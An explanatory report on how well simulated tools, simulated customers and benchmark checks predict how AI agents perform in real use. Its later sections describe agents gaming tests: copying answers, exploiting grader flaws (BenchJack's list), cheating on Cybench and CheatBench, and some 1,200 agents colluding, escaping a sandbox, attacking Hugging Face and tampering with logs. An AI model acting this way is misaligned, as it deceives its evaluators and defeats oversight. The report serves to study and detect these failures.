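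To test whether the check accepts correct work, the builder runs a reference solution, which is known to be correct. If the check rejects it, something is broken. This catches impossible tasks and faulty tools, but it would not have caught the pylint problem, because the human fix uses the function name that the tests expect. To find tests that are too narrow, a builder needs several different correct solutions.

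Checks on records also need to cover what should have stayed the same. OSWorld and WebArena examined only the parts of the system relevant to the task, so an agent could change the right setting, delete an unrelated folder and still pass. τ-bench avoids this by comparing the whole database. On a desktop computer, a complete comparison would detect harmless differences such as timestamps, and the builder would have to decide which to ignore.

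The builder should test a judge model by having people mark a sample of the same runs and comparing their marks with the judge's. The sample should include both good and bad work, since a judge that accepts everything will agree with people whenever the work is good. The builder should also repeat the test for new agents, because a judge that was accurate for earlier ones may not stay accurate. The Remote Labor Index's automated judge, for example, became too lenient with newer models.

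Zhu and colleagues removed 33 percentage points of overestimation from scores on CVE-Bench by repairing faults in it. The benchmark, which Zhu had helped build, tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. One check was supposed to confirm that an agent had made a database pause, a sign that a certain kind of attack had worked. It looked for the pause command in the database's log, but the command could appear there without ever running. This fault alone had raised scores by 32.5 percentage points. Agents also passed another check suspiciously often in trial runs, which led the researchers to a smaller fault. A server that should have been out of reach was accessible from inside the mock environment's own network. Cybersecurity experts confirmed the correction.

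Language models have made this kind of inspection much cheaper. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes BenchGuard, a system in which models compare a task's instructions, reference solution and check. It found 12 faults in a scientific programming benchmark, and the benchmark's authors confirmed them. A full audit of 50 complex biology tasks cost less than $15.

In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Their auditor, running on Claude Opus 4.7, reported major faults in 25.7% of all tasks and 20.6% of those that test agents or tool use. Mathematics had the lowest rate, at 13.2%, probably because a numerical answer is easy to check. Safety tests had the highest, at 42.2%, and their most common faults were in the marking.

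The percentages are rough because the auditor also makes mistakes. On Terminal-Bench 2, a test of agents that work through typed commands, an earlier version of the auditor found 14 of the 21 faults that the maintainers had independently repaired. Only 58.3% of its reports matched one of those repairs, although some of the others were real faults that the maintainers had missed. A builder can use such reports to decide what to examine, much as a developer can use ToolEmu's alarms, but should not delete a quarter of a benchmark based on a model's reports alone.

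### Requirements nobody wrote down

All these repairs compare a check with a statement of what the task requires, whether a description, a reference solution or an expert's opinion. They work less well when that statement is incomplete. Wang and colleagues observe that the specialists who write tasks are the least likely to state their assumptions, because they take them for granted. Another specialist in the same field may take them for granted too, and not notice that they are missing.

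In the Django password example, suppose the maintainers wanted passwords stored as numbers to work, but nobody had said so. Tests that omit this requirement would accept a patch the maintainers would reject, and tests that include it would reject the work of an agent that did everything in the request. A builder can avoid both errors only by knowing about the requirement and adding it to the request and the tests.

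In software tasks taken from public projects, the gap arises because much of the real requirement was in conversations or in the habits of the project. OpenAI points out that the requests and tests came out of long exchanges between contributors and maintainers, who could ask one another what they meant. Requirements missing from the task description are one reason maintainers reject many patches that pass the tests. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. This should produce descriptions and tests that match, but those developers will also have assumptions they don't think to write down.

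Once someone notices a false pass, builders can fix the test that allowed it, and the stronger test stays in place for every later agent. Supporters of mock environments are therefore right about the defects found so far. But builders would need a complete list of requirements to fix every false pass, and for most work, people discover some of their requirements only when they see a result that doesn't meet them. A shopkeeper may not think to forbid an agent from mentioning one customer's order to another until it happens.

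People can find some of these missing requirements before customers do by reading a random sample of passing runs. If 3% of an agent's passes were false, a sample of 100 would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one. So if a reader who knows the job finds nothing wrong in 100 passes, that is fairly good evidence that the rate is below 3% on that test, provided the faults are visible to a reader. People can then add a requirement to the check for each fault they find.

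## Do simulated tools and users behave like real ones?

Someone who reviews 100 passing runs and finds nothing wrong has checked what the agent did in the mock shop, but not whether the real shop would have responded the same way. An agent can act sensibly on a reply from a mock tool that the real tool would never have given.

A mock can leave out many details, such as product photographs the agent never looks at, without affecting the result. It needs to match the real system where a difference would change what the agent does or whether its action works. Testers often discover which differences matter only when the agent runs on the real system.

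### Where mock tools differ from real ones

Some differences are common enough that a builder can look for them in advance:

- Error messages: A real service often explains what was wrong with a request, and an agent can use the explanation to correct its next call. A mock that answers every bad request with "error" takes that help away.
- Permissions: A test account can often change everything, while a real employee's account may be able to view an order but not refund it.
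- Delays: Most mocks reply at once. A real payment service may be so slow that the agent assumes the payment failed and sends it again, charging the customer twice.
- Rate limits: An agent that looks up 300 orders one at a time may pass in a mock, but the real service may refuse its requests after the first 100.
- Hidden state: Real systems hold information the agent can't see, such as a fraud warning on an account, so the same request may work for one customer and fail for another.
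- Later changes: If the company adds a required step to its order system after someone has built the mock, the mock tests the agent on a system that no longer exists.

A builder who works only from a tool's documentation will miss many of these, because documentation often omits restrictions and error handling. In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They wanted to test agents on personal applications such as Slack, Instagram and the workplace application Lark, but these are tied to private accounts, so tests on the real services are hard to share or repeat.

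The researchers first ran valid calls on the real services. A language model then made these calls invalid, for example by leaving out a required field, using a number outside the allowed range, or combining contradictory settings, and they ran those too. From the recorded calls and replies, a language model wrote a Python program to simulate each tool.

To check the result, Wang and colleagues took 50 recorded interactions with Lark's 14 tools, 25 successful and 25 failed. For each interaction, they reconstructed the records as they stood before the call and loaded them into the mock, so that a missing user or calendar could not cause a mismatch. They did the same with a mock based on documentation alone.

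| Basis of the mock | Real successes that also succeeded in the mock | Real failures that also failed in the mock | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded calls | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 94% |
| Documentation alone | 12 of 25 | 17 of 25 | 58% |

Random guessing would have scored about 50%. The mock based on documentation rejected 13 calls that Lark had accepted, which the researchers attribute to restrictions that Lark doesn't have. A competent agent would fail in such a mock despite making valid calls. The mock also accepted eight calls that Lark had refused, so an agent could pass by doing something that wouldn't work in Lark.

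The 94% is impressive, but it comes from only 50 interactions with one application. With a sample that small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 98%. Small mismatches also add up over a long task. If an agent makes 20 calls and each independently has a 94% chance of succeeding or failing as the real call would, the chance that all 20 match is 0.94<sup>20</sup>, or about 29%. Many mismatches would be harmless, and in practice they would probably cluster on a few tools. But the researchers restored the correct records before every call, whereas in a continuous run one wrong reply can leave wrong records for the next call.

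### When a language model plays the tools

The mock tools in MCP-Persona are ordinary programs written by a language model. In other simulators, such as ToolEmu, a language model generates the response to every tool call, so it has to keep track of everything the agent has changed.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, simulate tools. For each of 400 tool calls, the model received the current records in full, the call and the tool's source code. It had to write the tool's reply and list every change the call would make to the records. The researchers ran the code to get the right answer.

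The models left the records correct at least 99% of the time when a call should have changed nothing, but got all the changes right only 10% to 23% of the time when a call required any. For calls that required one change, the success rate was 36% to 72%, depending on the model. For calls that required five, no model succeeded more than 4% of the time.

It is not unusual for one tool call to require five changes to the records. Cancelling an order, for example, may change its status, return the item to stock, create a refund, update the customer's balance and add a line to a log. A model simulating the tool might update the status without updating the stock, yet its reply to the agent can still be perfect. On calls that needed at least three changes, four of the models gave exactly the right reply in 50% to 64% of the cases where they got the records wrong. An agent that reads "order cancelled"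 cannot notice the mistake, and a check of the final records might then fail the agent for the simulator's error.

These results make the models look somewhat worse than they are. One wrong field counts as a complete failure, even if it is the exact time of an action, which the models couldn't work out from the information they had and few customers would care about. The models also ran without extended reasoning. But they had the source code and a correct set of records for every call, and a simulator in an ordinary test may have neither. A builder can avoid most of the problem by having ordinary code keep the records and using a language model only for text, such as a supplier's emails in *Vending-Bench*.

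Generated tools can accept inputs that real tools would reject. A stock-price service that expects the ticker "AAPL" would reject "Apple Inc.", although both are text. The simulator in *Gecko* caught every format error in one test, but only 71% of semantic errors like this one when GPT-4o was the helper model.

*Gecko* is one of the few papers to measure how much such faults change the final verdict. The researchers took GPT-4o's attempts at tasks from BFCL, a tool-use benchmark, and used BFCL's official evaluator to determine which had succeeded. A judge model then marked the same attempts twice, once with replies from the benchmark's tools and once with generated replies. The judge accepted 96.7% of the successful attempts with the benchmark's replies and 91.3% with the generated ones. It rejected 87.5% of the failed attempts both times.

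For an agent that truly succeeds 60% of the time, this would lower the pass rate from 63% to about 60%. About 92% of its passes would be real in either case. So in this test, generated replies mostly caused false fails, which are less dangerous than false passes for someone deciding whether to trust an agent. However, the "real" tools in this comparison were programs written for a benchmark, so the result shows how much accuracy is lost when a generated mock replaces a hand-written one. The loss from replacing a live service could be much larger.

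### Running real software in a test

A tester can avoid much of this uncertainty by giving the agent real software with test accounts and invented data. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach in Toolathlon, a benchmark with 108 tasks across 32 applications and 604 tools. In one task, the agent collects homework from emails, runs each student's program and enters the marks in Canvas, which universities use to manage courses. A separate script checks the result of each task.

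Li and colleagues used the ordinary online services for some applications, such as Google Calendar and Notion. Others were too hard to fill with realistic data. A Gmail inbox with messages from hundreds of people would require hundreds of accounts, and someone would have to reset it before each run. They therefore replaced Gmail with Poste.io, an open-source mail system they could run themselves, and the shop software Shopify with WooCommerce. Both replacements are real products, so they have real error messages and hidden rules, but not those of Gmail or Shopify.

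The benchmark shows what simpler mocks can leave out. Depending on the model, about 15% to 35% of runs included a tool reply too long to handle easily, such as the full source of a web page. Most models succeeded less often in those runs. All the models also caused tool errors, but models with more errors were not clearly less successful, perhaps because the error messages helped them understand the tool. If so, a mock with vague error messages would make some tasks harder than they are with the real tool.

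In 2025, the best agent completed 38.6% of the tasks. That figure can't be used to estimate how much a simulated version would have overstated the agent's ability, because the tasks also differ from those in simulated benchmarks. Measuring the effect of fidelity would require running the same agents on the same tasks with both real and simulated tools.

Realistic tasks took a lot of work to build. Each one took a graduate student four to six hours, and each round of checking took about five more. The researchers also repaired faults in many of the open-source connectors between the agent and the applications. These repairs were necessary for a fair test, but an agent in ordinary use might have to work with the unrepaired versions. Real services also keep changing, as the websites used in OSWorld did.

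Researchers can also use Toolathlon to test whether practice in a simulation helps with real software. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the developers of the Qwen models, describes simulators trained on more than ten million recorded interactions with real environments. It reports that agents trained in these simulations improved on Toolathlon, and that simulated training could produce larger gains than training in real environments alone. The small models in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* had shown such gains only on other mocks. If researchers outside the company reproduce the result, it is good evidence that some skills carry over from simulation to real software.

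The benefit of training in these simulations doesn't show that they are accurate enough to predict how an agent will perform. Part of that benefit came from making them deliberately difficult, for example by returning incomplete results so that the agent had to ask again. Such difficulties can be useful in training even if they are rare in reality, but they would make the score too low in a test meant to predict real performance.

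### People in place of the simulated customer

A simulated customer is harder to check than a simulated tool because no source code defines the right behaviour. The best available comparison is with people doing the same task. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in τ-bench. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, producing 495 conversations. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 with both the human and the simulated customers.

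People playing the customer were much more abrupt than GPT-4o. Of their messages, 29% had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15.3% were polite, compared with 49%. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed only those, had to try again when the login failed, and wasn't sure which order it was. GPT-4o gave its details in full sentences and finished in three turns, while the person took eight.

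Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers create an "easy mode" for agents. The agent passed 63.6% of the tasks with people, but it did better with most of the general-purpose models that played customers, passing up to 77.8%. A company that relied on the most favourable simulator would have expected about 22 failures in every 100 conversations, but would have had about 36 with people.

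Some of that difference may come from the experiment. The participants followed written instructions about somebody else's order and could misread or forget them. A real customer knows what she bought and why she wants to return it. But she may be angrier or less patient than someone paid to play her, and the researchers had removed conversations in which people played the part badly. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

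### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combined their comparisons into a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index. It is the average of six parts.

Four parts compare behaviour: communication style, how much information the customer gives and when, how the customer asks for or gives clarification, and how the customer reacts when things go wrong. Each rests on several simple counts, such as the share of polite messages. If the simulator's value is *M* and the people's value is *H*, the score for that count is

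100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*).

Equal values score 100. For politeness, GPT-4o's 49% and the people's 15.3% give about 48.

For the fifth part, the researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty and find the gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people at each level. The average gap, weighted by the number of tasks at each level, is the calibration error. For the sixth part, the simulator fills in the same survey about the agent as the people did, and the researchers measure how far its ratings are from the people's. They subtract each error from 1 and multiply the result by 100 before including it in the average.

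Different groups of people don't behave identically either. Compared with one another, they scored 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

| Who played the customer | Communication style (higher is closer to people) | Calibration error (lower is better) | User-Sim Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another group of people | 87.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
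| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 0.096 | 71.2 |

The total can mislead a tester who mainly wants to predict success rates. GPT-4o sounded less like a person than GPT-5.1 did and had a lower index, but the agent's results with GPT-4o were much closer to its results with people, and almost as close as its results with a second group of people. A simulated user that sounds less natural can therefore still provide a better test. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the parts separately for this reason.

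Making a simulator behave more like a person is not straightforward. The researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration. On 50 tasks, it became less polite, as intended, but it expressed doubt about twice as often as people did. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

Four models that other researchers had specially trained to imitate users or people did no better, scoring between 46.9 and 67.2. One of them sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The agent succeeded less often with these four than with people, and Zhou and colleagues think this was because the models followed their instructions poorly. A low success rate doesn't show that a simulator is realistic. Three of the four had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger models trained on real conversations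 might do better.

### What the people thought of the agent

After each conversation, the participants said whether the agent had completed their task and rated its work. Their answers were largely unrelated to the results of the τ-bench check. They judged 70.6% of the runs that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall quality were almost the same for passing and failing runs.

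The check may still have been right where people disagreed with it. A customer can't see the database and, like Microsoft's traveller with the quiet room, may believe a false report. A participant who forgot part of the instructions might also be satisfied because the agent did everything they asked, even though the final records didn't match the expected ones. Conversely, an agent that correctly refuses a forbidden refund passes the check, but the customer doesn't get the refund. The check passed 81% of the conversations in which people said that policy had prevented the task.

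A shop needs both the check and the survey because an agent can record the right refund and still annoy customers, or please them while recording the wrong one. Simulated customers can't yet replace real ones in the survey. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than people did, and was also more willing to use it again.

### Who the simulated customer represents

Two months before Zhou's study, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using GPT-4o as the agent.

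In the first comparison, only the model that played the customer in the 115 retail tasks changed. The same agent had a success rate of 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two companies that test their agents with different simulated customers could easily mistake a gap of this size for a difference between the agents.

To compare simulated customers with people, the researchers chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent had never passed in five runs with a simulated customer to tasks it had always passed. Its average success rate on these tasks with simulated customers was therefore 50%. With people in the United States, the average was similar, at 45.2%, but the gap at each level averaged 15.1 points. On tasks the agent had passed in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded with only 39.0% of people. On tasks it had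 never passed in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8%.

The result for the hardest tasks is probably exaggerated. An agent with a 30% chance of success will fail five times in a row about 17% of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks may have had an unlucky set of simulated runs. More runs with the same simulated customer would probably have produced a few passes. Bad luck is a less likely explanation for the overestimate at the 60% level, although that result comes from only three tasks.

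The error also depended on who the customer was. Seshadri and colleagues compared White speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary:

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
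| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference between the two American groups remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. It was largest among people over 55, with success rates of 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 people in that age group spoke AAVE. The differences in success between countries were small enough to be due to chance. Because the American groups differed in both race and dialect, the study can't separate the effects of each.

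A single pass rate from tests with a simulated customer would hide differences in how often the agent fails for different groups of customers. A shop whose customers mostly speak African American Vernacular English (AAVE) could see far more failures than the test predicted.

### Where the two studies agree

Both studies found that simulated customers are far too polite and that the agent usually does better with them than with people. Zhou and colleagues emphasise this overall advantage, while Seshadri and colleagues found that simulation also made some hard tasks look harder than they are. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies used different agents, tasks and simulators. The studies also complement each other, since one has many more tasks and simulators and the other has a wider range of people.

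Studies disagree on whether better instructions can make simulated users more accurate. Seshadri and colleagues found that telling the simulated customer to be less polite reduced the error for some of the groups it had represented worst. In Zhou's experiment, instructions to change many habits at once made the simulation worse overall. A tester could try one change at a time and compare the results with human conversations that weren't used to choose the change.

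Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to see why they failed. The agent alone caused 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones, while the customer alone caused 62.2% of the human failures. Simulated customers mostly test whether the agent carries out a clear request correctly, whereas with people the agent also has to notice when a request is incomplete or mistaken.

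### Is it enough to rank agents correctly?

Supporters of simulation can reply that a mock doesn't need to predict the exact success rate. If every agent scores ten points too high, the best one still comes first, and a developer can see whether a new version has improved. This defence is reasonable as long as the error is about the same for every agent.

Simulated customers may rank agents differently from real ones. Suppose one agent carries out clear instructions almost perfectly but rarely asks questions, and another makes slightly more mistakes but is good at finding out what a confused customer wants. Simulated customers who explain everything at the start would favour the first agent, and real customers might favour the second. The difference in the causes of failure suggests that this could happen, but neither study shows that it does, because each tested only one agent with people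 and so has no human ranking to compare with a simulated one.

Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their work with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and the five simulators they tried kept largely the same order on the User-Sim Index. This suggests that a simulator's habits don't depend much on the agent it talks to, but it doesn't show whether the agents would rank in the same order with real people. The consistent rankings from automated judges on customer-service and freelance work don't show this either, because those judges graded the same work, with no change of customer.

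Even a correct ranking can't tell the shopkeeper whether the best agent is good enough to handle returns.

Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated customers to compare many agents, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain with people and reporting whether the ranking holds. The closer the agents are in performance, the larger that set must be. If two agents succeed about 60% of the time and differ by ten points, it takes about 185 independent conversations with each to be reasonably sure that the difference is not due to chance. A five-point difference takes about 740. It is therefore practical to confirm large differences with people, but many of the small gaps on simulated leaderboards will remain unconfirmed.

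## Does the agent do the task or only satisfy the check?

The shopkeeper also assumed that an agent that passes the test was trying to do the task. Even with realistic tools and customers, a pass doesn't establish this, because an agent can pass by looking up the answer or changing the score.

Some false passes are accidents. The coding agent that mishandled missing values in seaborn had tried to fix the problem, and its patch passed because the test did not cover its mistake. But an agent that finds the finished fix in the project's history and copies it is gaming the test.

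A pass rate is much harder to correct when the agent games the check. If false passes are accidental, a tester can measure what share of bad runs the check accepts and adjust the pass rate. But if the agent looks for gaps in the check, that share depends on how good the agent is at finding them. A check that accepts 5% of ordinary failures might accept every failed run of an agent that has learned to alter its score.

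CAISI, part of the US standards institute NIST, defines cheating broadly. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman write that a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the test works in practice, so that its success no longer measures the intended ability. The model may get hold of the answer (solution contamination) or exploit the scoring (grader gaming). It can cheat without breaking a stated rule or knowing that it is doing anything wrong. According to NIST's *Background*, the validity of the measurement depends on whether the solution went against the evaluator's intent.

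### How training can reward a shortcut

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. The model tries an exercise many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring attempts. If a shortcut gets full marks, training reinforces it as much as it reinforces doing the task.

Suppose honest attempts at an exercise succeed 20% of the time, while a shortcut fools the scorer 90% of the time. If the developer gives zero to any shortcut it catches, the shortcut still scores higher on average unless the developer catches at least about 78% of them (1 − 0.2/0.9). If honest attempts succeed only 5% of the time, the developer has to catch about 94%. The incentive to take the shortcut is therefore strongest on the hardest exercises, although a negative score for caught shortcuts would reduce it.

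Even a reward for honesty can teach agents to satisfy the check without doing the task. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a training run that Anthropic rolled back because the agents had learned to earn an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear relationship between a model's capability and how much it cheats, and AISI concludes that much depends on how a developer trains its models.

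### The Berkeley demonstration

In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that an agent they had built to game benchmarks could get high scores on eight leading ones without solving a single task. It scored 100% on five, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld, as Buntz (2026) reported in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*.

The team then automated the search for such weaknesses. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, describe BenchJack, a system in which a coding agent reads a benchmark's code, lists its flaws and builds a program to exploit them. The program has to run the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions that a model would have during the test. BenchJack produced working exploits for all ten benchmarks it examined, with near-perfect scores on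 nine. It found 219 flaws, of eight kinds:

- The agent shares a space with the grader and can change things the grader relies on.
- The answers are within the agent's reach, in a local file or on a public website.
- The grader runs code that the agent supplied.
- A judge model reads the agent's work without protection against instructions hidden in it.
- A text match is so loose that a wrong answer containing the right words passes.
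- The scoring looks for something easier than the task, such as whether a file is present instead of whether its contents are correct.
- The grader trusts reports, such as test results, that the agent could have altered.
- The agent has permissions it doesn't need, such as unrestricted internet access.

SWE-bench runs its tests in the same container as the agent's patch, and Wang and colleagues found that a patch could change the reported results without touching the test files. Zhu and colleagues had judged in 2025 that agents could tamper with the tests in SWE-Lancer but not in SWE-bench.

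These scores show that the benchmarks can be exploited, but they don't measure how often models do so in normal use. The Berkeley agent was deliberately looking for exploits, and BenchJack could study the grading code first. An agent doing ordinary work isn't told to look for exploits and often can't see the grader. Even if an exploit can score 100% on a benchmark, the results on its leaderboard may have been achieved without one.

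At least one published score benefited from a flaw of this kind. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench, but according to Wang and colleagues, the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' histories.

Wang and colleagues also used BenchJack to repair benchmarks, alternating between attacks and fixes. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, the share of tasks it could exploit fell from nearly 100% to under 10%. On WebArena and OSWorld, it could exploit no tasks after at most three rounds. This supports the view that builders can repair most faults in mocks, although BenchJack both found the flaws and tested the fixes. A different attacker might still find exploits, just as new prompt injections succeed against agents that resist the old ones.

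### What models do without encouragement

Finding out how often models game a test of their own accord requires reading what they did. The security company Dreadnode did this for 22 models from seven developers in *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026). The study used 23 challenges from Cybench, a hacking benchmark in which the agent has to find a hidden string called a flag. The challenges come from past competitions, so solutions are available online, and the agents had a web search tool.

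Each model tried each challenge once under each of three sets of instructions, for 1,518 runs in total. A judge model read every transcript, and a simple program searched for suspicious commands that the judge had missed. The judge then reconsidered any disagreements, and a person settled any that remained. The researchers counted it as cheating if an agent searched for the particular challenge or looked for the flag in the files of its test environment. Reading about a general hacking technique was allowed.

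When given no instruction about cheating, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. The models passed 210 of 506 runs (41.5%), but 78 of those passes (37.1%) involved cheating. The researchers' solve rate, which counts only passes without cheating, was 26.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each passed 19 runs, but GPT-5.5 passed 15 without cheating and Opus passed eight.

The two other sets of instructions told the agents not to cheat:

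| Instruction | Runs with a cheating attempt | Passes that involved cheating | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about cheating | 33.0% | 78 of 210 | 26.1% |
| Solve the challenge legitimately | 18.6% | 30 of 204 | 36.0% |
| Cheating means automatic failure | 8.5% | 11 of 185 | 34.4% |

The solve rate rose when the researchers discouraged cheating, probably because models that would have looked up the answer tried the challenge instead and sometimes solved it. Opus 4.8 went from eight clean passes to 20 under the milder instruction. So the 26.1% is how often the models succeeded honestly, which may be less often than they could have. If they could honestly solve about 35% of the challenges, the original pass rate overstated their ability by six or seven points instead of 15.

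Even with the threat of automatic failure, eight models had passes that involved cheating. The number of runs with web searches for solutions fell from 161 to 25, but the number with searches of the test environment rose from 15 to 20. In seven cases, the model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it. In a shorter account of the study, Kouremetis (2026) wrote that the instructions made four models cheat more. The full paper treats such increases as indistinguishable from chance, since each model had only one attempt per challenge.

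Nobody forbade web searches in the first set of runs, and a person with a browser might well have looked up the challenge too. The 37.1% is therefore good evidence that the Cybench score mixes hacking skill with the ability to find answers, but weaker evidence that the models knowingly broke rules. The seven cases in which a model acknowledged the rule are much better evidence of that.

AISI defines cheating more narrowly, as going outside the task's scope or doing something the rules prohibit. All five models it tested still attempted to cheat in its hacking evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. In Dreadnode's runs without instructions, the same model attempted to cheat on 56.5% of the challenges.

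### Why earlier audits found so little

Hamin and Edelman reported successful cheating in 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs. A later audit, Meerkat, found it in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4%.

The audits used different denominators, but this explains little of the gap. CAISI's figure is a share of all runs. Dreadnode's 78 passes are 15% of all runs without anti-cheating instructions, which is still about 50 times CAISI's figure. Meerkat's 3.4% is directly comparable in form with the 37.1%.

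Dreadnode's broader definition accounts for some of the rest. Dreadnode counted a run as a cheated pass if the agent searched for the challenge by name, even if it found nothing useful and then solved the problem itself. Meerkat counted cases in which the agent actually used a public solution or overwrote the tests.

Kouremetis and colleagues also suggest that other testers' standard instructions may have suppressed cheating. This can't explain CAISI's low figure, because *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that CAISI had not told models to avoid looking up flags or solutions on Cybench. The difference in tools seems a more likely explanation. Dreadnode's agents had a ready-made search tool, while the models CAISI caught used coding tools to reach the web. Dreadnode also tested newer models, and CAISI describes its own rates as lower bounds. Running both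 audits on the same transcripts would show how much of the difference comes from detection.

### Traps for dishonest agents

CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, deliberately includes loopholes, whereas an ordinary benchmark reveals gaming only if it happens to contain one. In one task, the agent must use visual clues to work out where a photograph was taken. The image's metadata names a file containing coordinates. The agent may notice this without penalty, but opening the file counts as cheating.

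The benchmark covers ten kinds of work. For nine, the score is the share of runs or tasks in which the agent tries to cheat. For the tenth, it is how far the agent shifts its estimates towards the user's opinions. The average score across all ten ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. GPT-6 Astra scored 47% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46%.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. Fable 5.1 cheated in every run of the office-work task, where it could read a competitor's finished work, but in only 2% of board games. The software around the model also matters. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 41.6% in Meta's own software and 96.6% in a general-purpose alternative. Both figures exclude the opinion test.

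In another task, a manager assesses the agent's skill by having it design a protein that binds to a given target. After seven of its designs were rejected, Claude Opus 5 went looking for a colleague's work. It wrote that it shouldn't look at the colleague's file because using someone else's designs would misrepresent its abilities, but it opened the file in its next tool call.

An agent could not have passed that check honestly, because the checker accepts only a few planted designs. In the photograph task, the checker compares the agent's answer with random coordinates unrelated to the real location. These scores therefore come from agents whose honest attempts keep failing while an accepted answer is available to them. An agent that can do its job honestly may have much less reason to cheat.

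Phan and colleagues found direct evidence that a task's apparent difficulty affects how the agent behaves. They repeated a chess test in which the agent could secretly consult a chess program. When the instructions said the test was whether the agent could beat the best chess algorithms, GPT-6 Astra consulted the program in 90% of 20 games. When the instructions said the test was of ability against other players, the rate fell to 15%.

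Phan and colleagues point out that a low score on CheatBench means only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that they had planned, so it doesn't prove that the agent is honest.

### Three scores for one model

Cheating can make a headline result almost meaningless. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task it could complete half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

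The estimate depended on what METR did with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each way of scoring the cheating runs rests on a different assumption about what the model would have done honestly. Counting them as failures assumes that it would have failed, which Dreadnode's results for Opus 4.8 show can be badly wrong. Counting them as successes assumes that it could have done the work. Discarding them is not neutral either, because the cheating was concentrated in the long tasks that are most informative, and METR was left without data for several of them.

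METR normally reports the first figure but did not consider any of the three robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. Someone who saw only the score that counted every pass would have thought the model could do tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In pursuit of a score, the agents broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets, including many benchmarks. OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR and the research organisation Redwood Research published an independent investigation the same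 day.

About 1,200 agents were supposed to work separately but communicated through an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that within four hours they had a cheat that worked across ExploitGym. They then spent days researching together how to make the scorer accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they seem to have been mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. OpenAI also identified reward gaming as a contributing factor. The agents already had a way to avoid the intended work, but they still needed the scorer to accept it.

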